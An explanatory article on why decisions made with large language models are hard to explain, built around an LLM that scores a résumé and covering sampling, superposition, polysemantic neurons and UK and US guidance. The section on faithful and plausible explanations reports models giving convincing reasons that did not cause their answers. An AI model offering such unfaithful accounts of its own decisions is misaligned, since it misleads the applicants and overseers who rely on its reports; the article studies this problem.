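# The explainability of decisions made with large language models

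## What is the explainability problem?

The explainability problem, or black box problem, is the difficulty of explaining how an artificial intelligence (AI) system arrived at a particular output. It is especially acute for large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train an LLM on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and firms then use the model to answer questions, score documents or make decisions. The developers can look up every number inside the model, but nobody can yet use those numbers to fully explain why a particular prompt led to a particular answer. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, states that humans do not generally understand how a language model predicts even the next piece of text.

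This matters in practice when something important to a person depends on the output. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a blog post by the law firm Debevoise, describes the usual argument against using LLMs for decisions about job interviews, mortgages, insurance and college admissions, which is that people are entitled to know how such decisions were made and an LLM cannot explain them. Debevoise replies that this argument assumes that nobody knows how LLMs reach decisions and that people do know how humans reach them. How far either assumption holds depends on what counts as an explanation, which could be an account of the process, the data, the choice of model, the model's inner workings or the main reasons for the decision.

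### A résumé that scores 4

Suppose a firm has more applicants than it can interview. It gives each résumé to an LLM, together with a description of the job, and asks for a score from 1 to 10. Applicants who score 6 or more get an interview. One applicant scores 4, receives a rejection and asks why. (The scale comes from Debevoise, whose own example is a tool that scores résumés on a blend of grades, work experience and public service.)

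The applicant might want an explanation in order to correct an error, to appeal, or to do better next time, and each purpose requires different information. To find an error, the applicant has to see the facts used in the score, since the software that read the file may have left out a job. To appeal, the applicant needs the grounds of the decision, to argue that one of them is irrelevant or unlawful. To do better next time, the applicant needs to know what change would have raised the score from 4 to 6. A true reason can be useless for this last purpose. For example, an applicant can complain that the year of graduation lowered the score but has no way to change that year.

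The firm is less interested in any single score. It wants to know whether the model systematically rejects good candidates and how much its recruiters should rely on the scores. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) describes similar aims for explanation in general, which are to expose errors and possible bias and to help people decide whether and how to rely on an output.

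A regulator would ask whether scores depend on sex, race or any other legally protected characteristic, and who is responsible for the outcome. A pattern across thousands of applicants is more useful for answering the first question than an explanation of one applicant's score. The form of the explanation also matters. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that what a data scientist finds clear may confuse a judge. An explanation that helps the firm's engineers can therefore fail to help the applicant.

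### How a language model produces an answer

When the firm submits the résumé, software first splits the whole text, including the instructions, into tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character, according to *LLMs*, a page from Google's course on machine learning. A common word such as "university" may be one token, while an unusual surname may take several.

The model then converts each token into a list of numbers. It stores one list for every token in its fixed vocabulary, which has 50,000 tokens in the example used by the online lesson *architectural overview*. In many of the smaller models, each list contains 4,096 numbers, according to the blogger 0xkato in *How LLMs Actually Work*. The model also adds information about each token's position, because word order changes meaning.

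The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes new lists from the old ones, partly through an operation called attention. For each token, the layer calculates how relevant the tokens before it are, turns the results into proportions that add up to one, and mixes in information from those tokens in those proportions. After a few layers, the list for "manager" in "assistant manager" differs from the list for "manager" in "general manager", although both started out the same.

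An LLM's score for a résumé depends on two kinds of numbers. The parameters, of which a typical LLM has billions, are set during training and stay the same for every résumé. The activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular résumé, so they change with the input. No programmer writes a rule such as "two points for a relevant degree". If the model follows anything like that rule, it does so through the combined effect of a great many parameters, which makes it hard to trace a score back to its causes.

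The model uses the final lists to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In an invented example, the token "4" might get 55%, "5" might get 25%, "3" might get 12%, and all the others would share the remaining 8%. Software picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, repeating this process until it produces a token that marks the end. The same résumé and the same parameters could therefore have given the applicant a 5 on another run, though a 6 would have been unlikely. A complete explanation of the 4 would have to cover both why the model gave it most of the probability and how the random draw selected it.

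Many LLMs produce a chain of thought, which is text that sets out reasoning step by step, before they answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a model asked how many apples John has left if he has 5 and gives 2 to Jane. Instead of just "3", the model writes that John starts with 5 apples, that 5 − 2 = 3, and that he therefore has 3. For the résumé, a chain of thought might go through the degree, the jobs and a gap in employment, and end with the score.

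A chain of thought consists of output tokens, which the model produces in the same way as the answer itself. Each token becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, so the chain can change the score. But the chain is not a record of what the layers computed, and it can omit something that affected the score or give a lot of space to something that did not. The same caution applies to an explanation the model gives afterwards, when somebody asks why the score was 4.

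### Faithful and plausible explanations

Say the firm does ask the model for its reasons and passes on the reply, which is that the applicant has too little experience of managing people. This sounds right, because the job involves managing people. The applicant spends a year leading a team, applies again and scores another 4, because the name of a little-known university had been holding the score down all along.

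The explanation was plausible but not faithful. Agarwal and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding", and faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. Asking readers can test whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful, because that depends on how the model reached its decision. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Most people would find "Your résumé was set in two columns" an absurd reason for a 4, but it might be the true reason.

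Agarwal and colleagues give a small example from a real model. The prompt asked whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible, with "implausible" as option A and "plausible" as option B. The output was B, with the explanation that throw-ins are common in football and that a player of Silva's skill could well take one. When the two options were swapped, the output was B again, which now meant "implausible", with the explanation that midfielders do not usually take throws. Each explanation seems reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the option's position determined the answer and that the reasoning about football was added afterwards. One pair of outputs proves little, since model output depends partly on chance, and the example dates from early 2024. It does show what an unfaithful explanation looks like, and that readers cannot recognise it as unfaithful from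 its wording.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the models' fluency to training on vast amounts of human writing, followed by further training on human feedback. Both teach a model what a good reason sounds like. Sun warns that a convincing but unfaithful explanation can give users unjustified confidence and hide the fault they were looking for. Sun treats usefulness as a separate quality, since an explanation can be faithful and plausible and still not help the person who asked. Sun also regards every explanation as a simplification of what happens inside the model, which makes faithfulness a matter of degree.

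In research on hallucinations (the false statements that LLMs sometimes produce), "faithfulness" may also mean that an output sticks to what the user supplied. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) separates that sense from faithfulness to the model's own decision process, which is the only sense that matters here.

### Reported and revealed weights

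One way to detect an unfaithful explanation is to compare it with a long run of decisions by the same person or model.

Suppose a human recruiter says that experience matters most when she decides whom to interview. In her last hundred decisions, she interviewed 40 of the 50 applicants from well-known universities and 10 of the other 50. Experience made almost no difference, since she interviewed 26 of the 50 applicants with long experience and 24 of the 50 with little. Her reported weights (how much she says each factor counted) put experience first, but her revealed weights (how much each factor counted, as inferred from her choices) put the university first. She isn't necessarily lying, because she may not know how much each factor influenced her.

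Real files are messier, because applicants from well-known universities may also have better grades or better internships. Researchers therefore use regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. In its simplest form they look for the numbers b that best reproduce the recruiter's ratings in an equation such as

rating = b₀ + b₁ × experience + b₂ × university + b₃ × grades

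where each factor is on a comparable scale. A large b₂ and a small b₁ would mean that the university moved the ratings and experience hardly did.

McCoy (1988), in *The Rating Policies of Corporate and School District Recruiters*, compared the weights recruiters said they gave to three factors with the weights implied by their ratings of applicants. Fifty-nine recruiters of engineers and 48 recruiters of schoolteachers each received 36 made-up applicant sheets, which varied in grades, work experience and extracurricular activities. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they would recommend an interview, then divided 100 points among the three factors to show how much each had counted. McCoy estimated the implied weights by regression and converted them to the same 100-point scale. On average, the engineering recruiters gave grades 45 points, but their ratings implied 81. For the school recruiters,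 the figures were 49 and 83. One engineering recruiter reported a weight of 30 for grades, but the implied weight was 98.

The gap is large, but the setting may have widened it. McCoy considered whether busy recruiters had just glanced at the grades, and thought this unlikely because so many of them behaved alike. But the grades were the quickest thing on the sheet for all of them to read, so recruiters in a hurry could have behaved alike too. There is also evidence that people weigh information differently when the material is realistic. In *The Importance of Representative Design in Judgment Tasks* (2002), 40 recruiters judged either real résumés or simplified profiles of the same applicants, and relied on different factors in the two cases. In *Incentivized Resume Rating*, Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019) told employers that the résumés were hypothetical but used their ratings to match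 them with real job seekers, which gave the employers a reason to rate carefully.

The same comparison is possible for an LLM, and is easier in one respect, because a model can work through thousands of invented cases. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, had models choose between pairs of options such as two flats, estimated how much each attribute affected the choices, and separately asked the models how heavily they weighed each one. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each with four attributes rated low, medium or high. A regression fitted to these choices predicted about 80% of the models' choices in new cases. The attribute a model named as most important was also the most important in the regression about 61% of the time.

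Revealed weights have limits too. They describe a pattern in behaviour, and Freedman and Toni call theirs a reconstruction rather than direct access to the truth. A regression can also only estimate weights for the factors that somebody thought to include. If the recruiter in the example was responding to home addresses, and the addresses were correlated with the universities, the equation above would attribute the effect to the universities.

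### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Writers on this subject use three overlapping terms and disagree about what they mean. Debevoise defines transparency as telling people that they are dealing with AI or with something AI produced. *What explainable AI is, why it matters* defines it as access to information about a system's internal workings. A firm that put "we use AI to score applications" on its website would meet the first definition but fall far short of the second.

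Sources also define interpretability differently. Debevoise uses the word to mean how understandable and helpful an output is to the person who receives it, while the OECD article applies it to the process that leads from input to outcome. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that some researchers treat interpretability and explainability as the same thing and others keep them separate. Debevoise notes that no official definitions are widely accepted and that many existing ones are inconsistent.

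Here, "explainability" means how far someone can say how or why a decision was made. "Transparency" means disclosing that AI played a part, which is Debevoise's narrow sense of the word. "Interpretability" appears only in "mechanistic interpretability", which is research that uses a network's parameters and activations to try to work out what computations it performs.

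## Why is the internal reasoning of a large language model hard to explain?

The internal reasoning of an LLM is hard to explain because it is hard to say what the numbers in its computation mean. The difficulty is often attributed to randomness instead. Debevoise, for example, states that LLM outputs are "probabilistic and therefore defy step by step tracing", whereas older algorithms follow inspectable if-then rules and always return the same output for the same input. Chance usually does play a part in an LLM's output, but the computation is a very long series of simple arithmetic operations, and anyone who runs the model can record all of them.

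### Where chance comes in

Suppose the firm asks its model to reply to a résumé with one of three words, "advance", "reject" or "hold", and that each word is a single token. After the last layer, the model has computed a score for every token in its vocabulary. Say the scores are 2 for "advance", 1 for "reject" and 0 for "hold", and that all other tokens score too low to matter. A standard formula, called softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

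probability of a token = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all tokens

where e is about 2.718. The three values of e^(score) are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The software now takes the first random step by drawing a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.67, the output is "advance". If it is between 0.67 and 0.91, the output is "reject", and if it is higher, the output is "hold". Say the draw is 0.80, so the output is "reject". The firm can log the draw and the three probabilities, from which anyone can see that a draw of 0.50 would have sent the same applicant through to an interview. This fully explains the part that chance played, although the applicant may well find it outrageous.

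Randomness isn't what makes LLMs opaque. A decision made by coin toss is entirely random but very easy to explain. If the firm removed the draw and had the software always pick the token with the highest score, the output would be "advance" (though on shared servers a second run can still come out differently), but this would still not explain why "advance" scored 2 and not 0.

An engineer can also trace the 2 back through the layers. Much of the computation in each layer happens in units called neurons. In the simplest kind, a neuron multiplies each number in a token's list by one of its own parameters and adds up the results. It passes on the total if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise. If the list were 0.8, −1.2 and 0.5, and the parameters were 0.5, −0.3 and 0.4, the neuron would compute 0.40 + 0.36 + 0.20 = 0.96. The engineer could log every such calculation and have a complete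 account of the arithmetic, but still wouldn't know from it whether 0.96 has to do with management experience, the layout of the page, or something that no person would recognise.

Debevoise also compares LLMs to the immune system, which is a better argument than the one about probability. "I was run down and caught a virus at a party" is a good explanation of how someone got sick, even though the full biology is far too complicated to trace. For an LLM the situation is nearly the reverse, because researchers have the full detail but lack a short, meaningful answer.

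### Nobody wrote the rules

A reviewer of ordinary software can see what a variable called "years_experience" stands for because the programmer named it, but nobody names the numbers inside an LLM. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

Training starts from random parameters. As the model makes predictions, an algorithm shifts each parameter slightly in whichever direction would have made the correct tokens more probable. The procedure favours parameters that predict well, whether or not a person can understand them. It doesn't label anything or require any particular number to stand for a particular concept.

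The position of a number inside the model is arbitrary. If an engineer swaps two neurons in a layer, together with all the parameters attached to them, the model computes exactly the same outputs. The number of equivalent arrangements grows very fast with the number of neurons. Søgaard points out in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* that just ten elements can be arranged in more than 3.5 million ways. So a researcher who works out what a neuron does in one model cannot expect to find its counterpart in the same place in another.

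The model may also have learned concepts that people have no words for. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, and they say that a concept may have no natural human description. If such a concept lowered the résumé's score, it would be hard to explain the score correctly in terms like "grades" or "experience".

### Scale

Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released for anyone to download, has about 8 billion parameters and is small by current standards. Reading its parameters aloud at one per second would take more than 250 years. The model uses nearly all of them for every token, so it performs roughly 8 trillion multiplications to process a 1,000-token résumé before it produces the first token of its reply.

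Søgaard argues that size alone is enough to make a model opaque. Søgaard's test is to take a model that people can understand, add one property, and see whether they can still understand it. For example, a program might judge film reviews by weighing positive words against negative ones. For a 50-word review, the explanation might be that four positive words outweighed two negative ones, and for a 100-word review, that eight outweighed four. As the reviews get longer, the explanation eventually involves more words than anyone can keep in mind, although each step is just as simple.

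Søgaard applies the same test to other suspected causes and rejects them. One is the use of nonlinear functions, such as a neuron's rule of passing on only positive totals, but simple tax systems also use thresholds, and people cope with those. Another is that the numbers inside a network have no set meaning. Søgaard replies that scientists routinely combine quantities, as when they multiply mass by velocity to get momentum, and that a small model containing such combinations is still readable. Søgaard found no example in the literature of a small model whose outputs experts could not explain, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove size is the only cause.

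These models are also so large that any readable explanation has to leave almost everything out. Søgaard compares this to summarising *The Lord of the Rings* on one page, and then on half a page. Some methods can remove 95% of a network's parameters with only a small loss of performance, but even if this worked for Llama 3.1 8B, 400 million parameters would remain.

### Neurons with several meanings

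Many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The model's size would matter less if each neuron had one recognisable job, because researchers could then label the neurons and read off the labels. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical neuron for "blue". Its activation would be high at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and changing it would push the output towards or away from things connected with blue. Some real neurons come close to this.

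The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes neurons in image models that respond to both poetry and dice. It also reports that, in one small language model, the neurons researchers examined responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. The post cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, fewer than 2%, accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity. Some of the others may have failed because GPT-4 is an old model by now and a short explanation may not fully describe a complicated neuron.

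Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, make it hard to infer the reason for a decision from a log of activations. An engineer might find a neuron that was highly active when the model processed a job applicant's last job title, and that lowered the applicant's score. If the same neuron responds to job titles, names of ships and closing brackets in other texts, the engineer can't conclude that the job title itself counted against the applicant, because the neuron may have been responding to a bracket after it.

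A single function can also be spread over several neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make words starting with a vowel more likely after "an". They are in six different layers, which contain 86,016 neurons in total. Disabling any one of the six changed almost nothing, but disabling several at once began to disrupt the predictions. An engineer who tested neurons one at a time could therefore dismiss all six as irrelevant.

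Still, neurons are more useful for explaining a model than many researchers used to think. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how the same model chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce its preferences almost perfectly. A neuron can have several meanings across all text and still have a clear role in one narrow task. But verb agreement is much simpler than judging a résumé, and the result doesn't show that 200 neurons would be enough for that.

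### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is in French". The number of dimensions is the length of the list of numbers the model uses to represent features, for example 4,096.

Researchers often picture a feature as a direction in space. When the feature is present, the model adds that direction to its list of numbers. To measure how strongly the feature is present, the next layer multiplies the list by the direction, number by number, and adds up the results. If all the directions are at right angles to each other, the presence of one feature doesn't change the measurement of another. But a plane has room for only two such directions, and a space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096.

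Suppose a tiny network has two dimensions and has to store three features of a résumé: a forklift licence, published poetry and a diving certificate. It can place them 120 degrees apart, in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The readings are then as follows.

| Present in the résumé | Stored numbers | Forklift reading | Poetry reading | Diving reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift licence | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
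| Forklift licence and poetry | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network sets negative readings to zero, it handles one feature perfectly. A résumé with only a forklift licence reads 1 for the licence and 0 for the other two features. When two features are present, each reads 0.5, so a résumé with a definite forklift licence and published poetry looks like one with weak signs of both. When all three are present, the readings are the same as when none are.

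The example also shows how superposition leads to polysemantic neurons. The first stored number is 1 for a forklift licence and −0.5 for either poetry or a diving certificate. If that number is the activation of a neuron, the neuron responds to three unrelated things. Interpreting the activation requires knowing the directions of all three features. Knowing them makes this network easy to read, which fits Søgaard's view that small models are understandable. In a real LLM, researchers start out knowing neither the directions nor their number, and much of mechanistic interpretability consists of attempts to recover them.

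This way of storing features works well if they rarely occur together, because errors are then rare too. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that networks can learn it without being designed to. They trained very small networks to compress a set of artificial features into fewer numbers and then restore them. In one case, a network compressed five features into two dimensions. When the features were often present, it kept only the two most important. When they were rare, it stored more of them, with some interference. A purely linear version, which could not filter out negative readings, kept only as many features as it had dimensions. More recent toy experiments in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) found a similar split by size, with narrow networks dropping some features entirely and wide ones representing them all.

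Interference is much milder in large models. Two random directions in a space with m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m. With 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, so one active feature typically shifts the reading of another by about 0.016, compared with 0.5 in the example above. If 100 unrelated features are active at once, the shifts partly cancel and the total error is typically around 0.16. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of why this is tolerable. A text about the Eiffel Tower is unlikely to need the features for quantum physics as well, so the two sets of features can share space.

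The same work repeats a claim that 100 dimensions could easily hold 100,000 directions that are all between 88 and 92 degrees apart, which is mathematically impossible. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) cites a bound which implies that, among so many directions in 100 dimensions, at least one pair must be more than 5 degrees away from a right angle. A space can still hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions if the allowed range of angles is a little wider.

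It is less certain how much superposition occurs in real LLMs. The case is strong for tokens, because LLMs have to represent more than 50,000 of them in at most a few thousand dimensions, and Liu, Liu and Gore found strong superposition in four families of openly available models. Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis for more abstract features, such as "has managed people". They point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, so finding such neurons doesn't prove that superposition caused them. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far their results from toy models would carry over to real networks.

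A language model can also be designed to have fewer polysemantic neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model in which only a limited number of neurons can be active at once, and most of its neurons have a single meaning. This restriction tends to make predictions worse, but the results suggest that a moderately larger network can compensate. However, the firm in the example probably uses a model that was not built this way.

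### Long chains of reasoning

The steps described so far produce a single token. A model that reasons before it answers may write a chain of thought of 2,000 tokens about one résumé, running through all its layers again for each token. For Llama 3.1 8B, that would add about 16 trillion multiplications and 2,000 random draws.

Each token also depends on the ones before it. Suppose that at token 40 the model gives "solid" a probability of 0.5 and "limited" a probability of 0.4 as the word to describe the applicant's experience, and it samples "limited". The model then generates the remaining 1,960 tokens from a text that calls the experience limited, and the final score may be a 4 instead of a 6. To explain the 4, an engineer would have to find out that token 40 mattered, why the two words had such similar probabilities, and how "limited" affected the later tokens.

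Barez and colleagues report that most current methods for tracing a model's internal computation explain how it produced a single token. Summarising a computation that spans many tokens is still difficult.

### Secrecy and lack of expertise

People also call AI systems black boxes for reasons unrelated to neurons. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity. A company may keep its algorithm secret to protect itself from competitors or scrutiny. The people affected may lack the technical training to understand it. Or the algorithm may be hard for anyone to understand because of its scale and how machine learning works.

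The rejected applicant probably faces all three at once, and each has a different remedy. If the firm is keeping its instructions to the model secret, it can disclose them, or a court can order it to. If the applicant can't understand the technical documents, an expert can help. Neither remedy would explain what the activations mean. The distinction matters because a firm could say "it's a black box" when it just doesn't want to show its prompt.

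A large language model's internal reasoning can remain hard to explain even when specialists have full access to the model. Anyone can download the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B, and Shilov and colleagues used ten million prompts to search it for small groups of neurons that do the same job across many texts. On new prompts, such groups could account for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of cases, and of at least twelve layers in 3.3%. Most of the prompts remained unexplained, although this was only one method, limited to small groups of neurons, and other methods may explain more.

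### Comparison with older algorithms

Debevoise's contrast between LLMs and older algorithms is fair for a small decision tree. Suppose the firm had used a tree that gives a score of 4 to applicants with less than three years of experience. The others score 8 if their degree is relevant and 5 if it isn't. An applicant who scored 4 can immediately see why, and what would have changed the result.

Firms also use much larger models of this type. An ensemble combines the outputs of many trees, for instance by averaging them. If each of 1,000 trees scores the résumé using ten questions and the average score is 4, the explanation consists of 10,000 answers. More experience might raise the score in some trees and lower it in others, depending on the other answers. Søgaard similarly argues that most people would not understand a single tree with thousands of nested conditions. A reviewer with enough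 time could trace such a model, as Debevoise says, but could also trace an LLM.

Søgaard goes further and doubts that neural networks are any less inspectable than decision trees, since a network can generally be converted into an equivalent tree. But a typical branch of the converted tree would test whether a weighted sum of thousands of unnamed numbers is greater than zero. In the firm's ensemble, every branch tests a named fact, such as years of experience or the degree. A reviewer who can't follow how 10,000 of these tests produced a 4 can still list the facts that the trees used and check whether the applicant's home address was one of them.

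## What kinds of explanation can be given for a decision?

Debevoise's post distinguishes five categories of explainability: model, process, data, design and rationale. People often summarise it using only the first three, which are the examples in its opening summary. Rationale is the closest to what the rejected applicant wants to know.

### The five categories

Debevoise introduces four of the categories using the post's cover image, which a colleague named Diane made with GPT-4o, a model ChatGPT used at the time.

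Process explainability means being able to say what steps led to a decision and what people and AI each did. Diane worked with the model for 20 minutes on 16 July 2025, and a colleague, Avi, reviewed and approved the result. Debevoise could publish her first prompt, the first images, every later version and any changes Avi made.

Design explainability means being able to say which model produced the output, what its developer built it for and why somebody chose it. Debevoise, for example, considered GPT-4o the best ChatGPT model for images at the time, partly because it could put readable text in a picture and follow complicated instructions.

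Data explainability covers both the data used to train the model and the data given to it for the decision. Debevoise can give only part of this explanation. It knows what Diane typed and roughly what GPT-4o was trained on, but not which training data influenced this image.

Model explainability means being able to say which internal mechanisms caused the output. Debevoise knows almost nothing about why the model gave the post's cover image its font and colours, or why it put the circles where it did. This hardly matters for a cover image, because readers only need to know that AI made it, and it has to suit the post.

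Debevoise uses a refused mortgage to introduce rationale explainability, which means being able to name the factors that weighed most in a decision. The lender gives three reasons in its letter: a low credit score, high debts relative to income, and a property worth too little to secure the loan. It attributes the low score to two overdue accounts and heavy use of available credit. The applicant can then check whether the accounts were overdue, appeal, or pay off some debt before trying again. US law entitles the applicant to specific reasons like these, and Debevoise argues that a full account of how every factor combined is unnecessary and often impossible.

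The mortgage is an easier case than the résumé, though. Debevoise assumes that a conventional scoring algorithm made a recommendation and that a human underwriter then reviewed the file. That kind of algorithm uses named quantities, such as the number of overdue accounts, so the lender can calculate which of them lowered the score. An LLM that reads a résumé has no such list inside it. The mortgage example shows what a useful rationale looks like, but it gives no reason to think that an LLM can supply one.

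Debevoise also describes model explainability in two ways. In the appendix it means understanding the inner workings that produced an output, while in the mortgage example it means knowing every factor and how much each one counted. Either is possible without the other. A regression on thousands of scores might give good estimates of the factors' weights without revealing anything about the neurons, and a researcher might find neurons that affect the score without being able to list the factors. The sections that follow use "model explainability" only for the internal mechanisms and treat the factors' weights as part of the rationale.

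### The five categories applied to the résumé

| Kind of explanation | What the applicant would ask | Who could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Process | What happened to my résumé between upload and rejection, and did a person read it? | The firm, if it kept records |
| Design | Which model scored me, what was it made for, and why did you choose it? | The firm for the choice, the developer for how it built the model |
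| Data | What did the model learn from, and what did it receive about me? | The developer for the training data, the firm for my file |
| Model | What happened inside the model to produce a 4? | Nobody in full; researchers with access to the parameters, in part |
| Rationale | What lowered my score the most? | The firm or an outside tester, by experiment |

Several organisations may each hold some of the answers. Suppose the firm bought its scoring tool from a vendor that built it on another company's LLM. The LLM's developer knows what the model was trained on, the vendor wrote the instructions, and the firm chose 6 as the cut-off. The applicant has dealt only with the firm, which may need help to answer half of the questions in the table.

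The instructions to the model are also hard to classify. If the vendor's prompt includes "prefer candidates who live within an hour of the office", that instruction could explain the 4 better than anything in the résumé. Debevoise mentions Diane's prompts under process and her inputs again under data. A firm that agreed to disclose "the data" could therefore hand over the résumé, withhold the prompt, and claim to have kept its promise.

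### The UK guidance

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator until September 2026, had already drawn up a more detailed scheme with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. They published it in May 2020, according to Abigail Hackston of the ICO in *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI'* (2021). An independent review of the UK's AI industry had recommended something similar in 2017. The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* states that the guidance sets out good practice and is not a statutory code.

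The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes process-based explanations, which show that an organisation designed and ran its system responsibly, from outcome-based explanations, which describe to a person what happened in a particular decision. It then describes six types of explanation, most of which have both a process-based and an outcome-based part.

| ICO type | What it could tell the applicant | Closest category in Debevoise |
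|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the score was 4, in plain language | Rationale and model |
| Responsibility | Who runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review | Process |
| Data | What was in the file, and what trained the model | Data |
| Fairness | Whether a similar applicant of another sex or ethnicity would have got the same result | None |
| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the scores are | None, with some overlap with design |
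| Impact | What the score means for the applicant, and what such systems do to society | None |

The ICO uses "process" mostly to mean governance, such as whether the firm tested its system for bias before using it, while Debevoise uses it to mean the steps behind a given output. A log of what happened to this one résumé would count as a process explanation for Debevoise, but the ICO would probably call it outcome-based.

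The ICO also defines rationale more broadly. It says an organisation should work out how the model's variables and rules turn inputs into outputs, then explain this in everyday language and relate it to the person's circumstances. The ICO adds that this requires knowing how the algorithm works. This is reasonable advice for a decision tree, but nobody fully understands how an LLM works, so an organisation using one would have to get its plain-language reasons some other way.

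The biggest gap in Debevoise's scheme is fairness. The ICO suggests using counterfactual scenarios to check whether someone with similar characteristics, but of a different ethnicity or gender, would have received the same decision. The hiring firm could do this by changing the name on the résumé and scoring it again. An applicant who suspects discrimination may care more about that result than about anything in Debevoise's five categories, and the firm can get it without examining the model's internal workings.

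Explanations also differ in purpose. The ICO regards an explanation's main aim as justifying the result to the person it affects, by showing that the organisation acted responsibly and making the reasoning clear. But reasons that did not cause a decision can still justify it. Suppose three experienced recruiters read the résumé and agree that it is weak, while the model gave it a 4 because of its two-column layout. The recruiters' opinions are good grounds for the rejection, but they don't explain the score, and the model may later reject a strong candidate who used the same layout.

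The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* now carries a notice that it is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025. Its six types of explanation have not changed. The ICO had not published a revised version by the time a new regulator replaced it, and *Technology*, the ICO's list of guidance in preparation, has no entry for one.

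Other guidance may supersede it. In March 2026 the ICO published a draft on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). It covers decisions that significantly affect people and involve no meaningful human judgement. An organisation would have to give a concise rationale for each such decision, and should tell the person which factors contributed to it. The ICO (2026) took comments until 29 May and planned to publish the final version in winter 2026. The draft will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, with the same role and powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described the code as forthcoming.

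### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approached the problem from another direction. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, list properties that an explainable system should have:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its process.
- Meaningful: the people who are supposed to use the explanation can understand it.
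- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

These are mostly standards of quality, so they don't correspond one to one with Debevoise's categories. For example, both a process explanation and a rationale can be accurate or inaccurate. NIST also uses "process" very broadly, to include procedures, design, workflow, documentation and information about data, which would cover three of Debevoise's categories.

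The principles are most useful for separating an explanation that people understand from one that is true. If the model wrongly gives a lack of management experience as the reason for the 4, the explanation still satisfies the first two principles, because it gives a reason the applicant understands. Phillips and colleagues point out that neither principle requires an explanation to be correct. Only the principle of explanation accuracy does, and it is close to what language model researchers call faithfulness. Debevoise has no equivalent test for a rationale.

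Phillips and colleagues also separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. The firm's model might correctly reject a weak candidate but give a false reason, or wrongly reject a strong candidate and accurately identify the university's name as the cause. The second explanation is much more useful because it exposes the mistake.

An accurate explanation doesn't have to be complete. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who describes a new finding in detail to a colleague, more simply to an undergraduate, and differently again to friends. A short rationale given to an applicant can leave out a great deal and still be accurate, as long as the factors it names were the main ones in the decision.

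The fourth principle, knowledge limits, concerns cases in which the system shouldn't give an answer. If someone submits a photograph of an apple to a system that identifies birds, the system should report that it can't find a bird. If the picture is too blurry, it should report that instead of guessing a species. In the résumé example, the software that extracts the text might return an almost blank page, or the résumé might be in a language the firm never tested. In either case, the system should pass the file to a person without scoring it, because a score of 4 would be a mistake even if it were well explained. The ICO comes closest to this principle under safety and performance, where it recommends giving people error rates and a clear indication of uncertainty.

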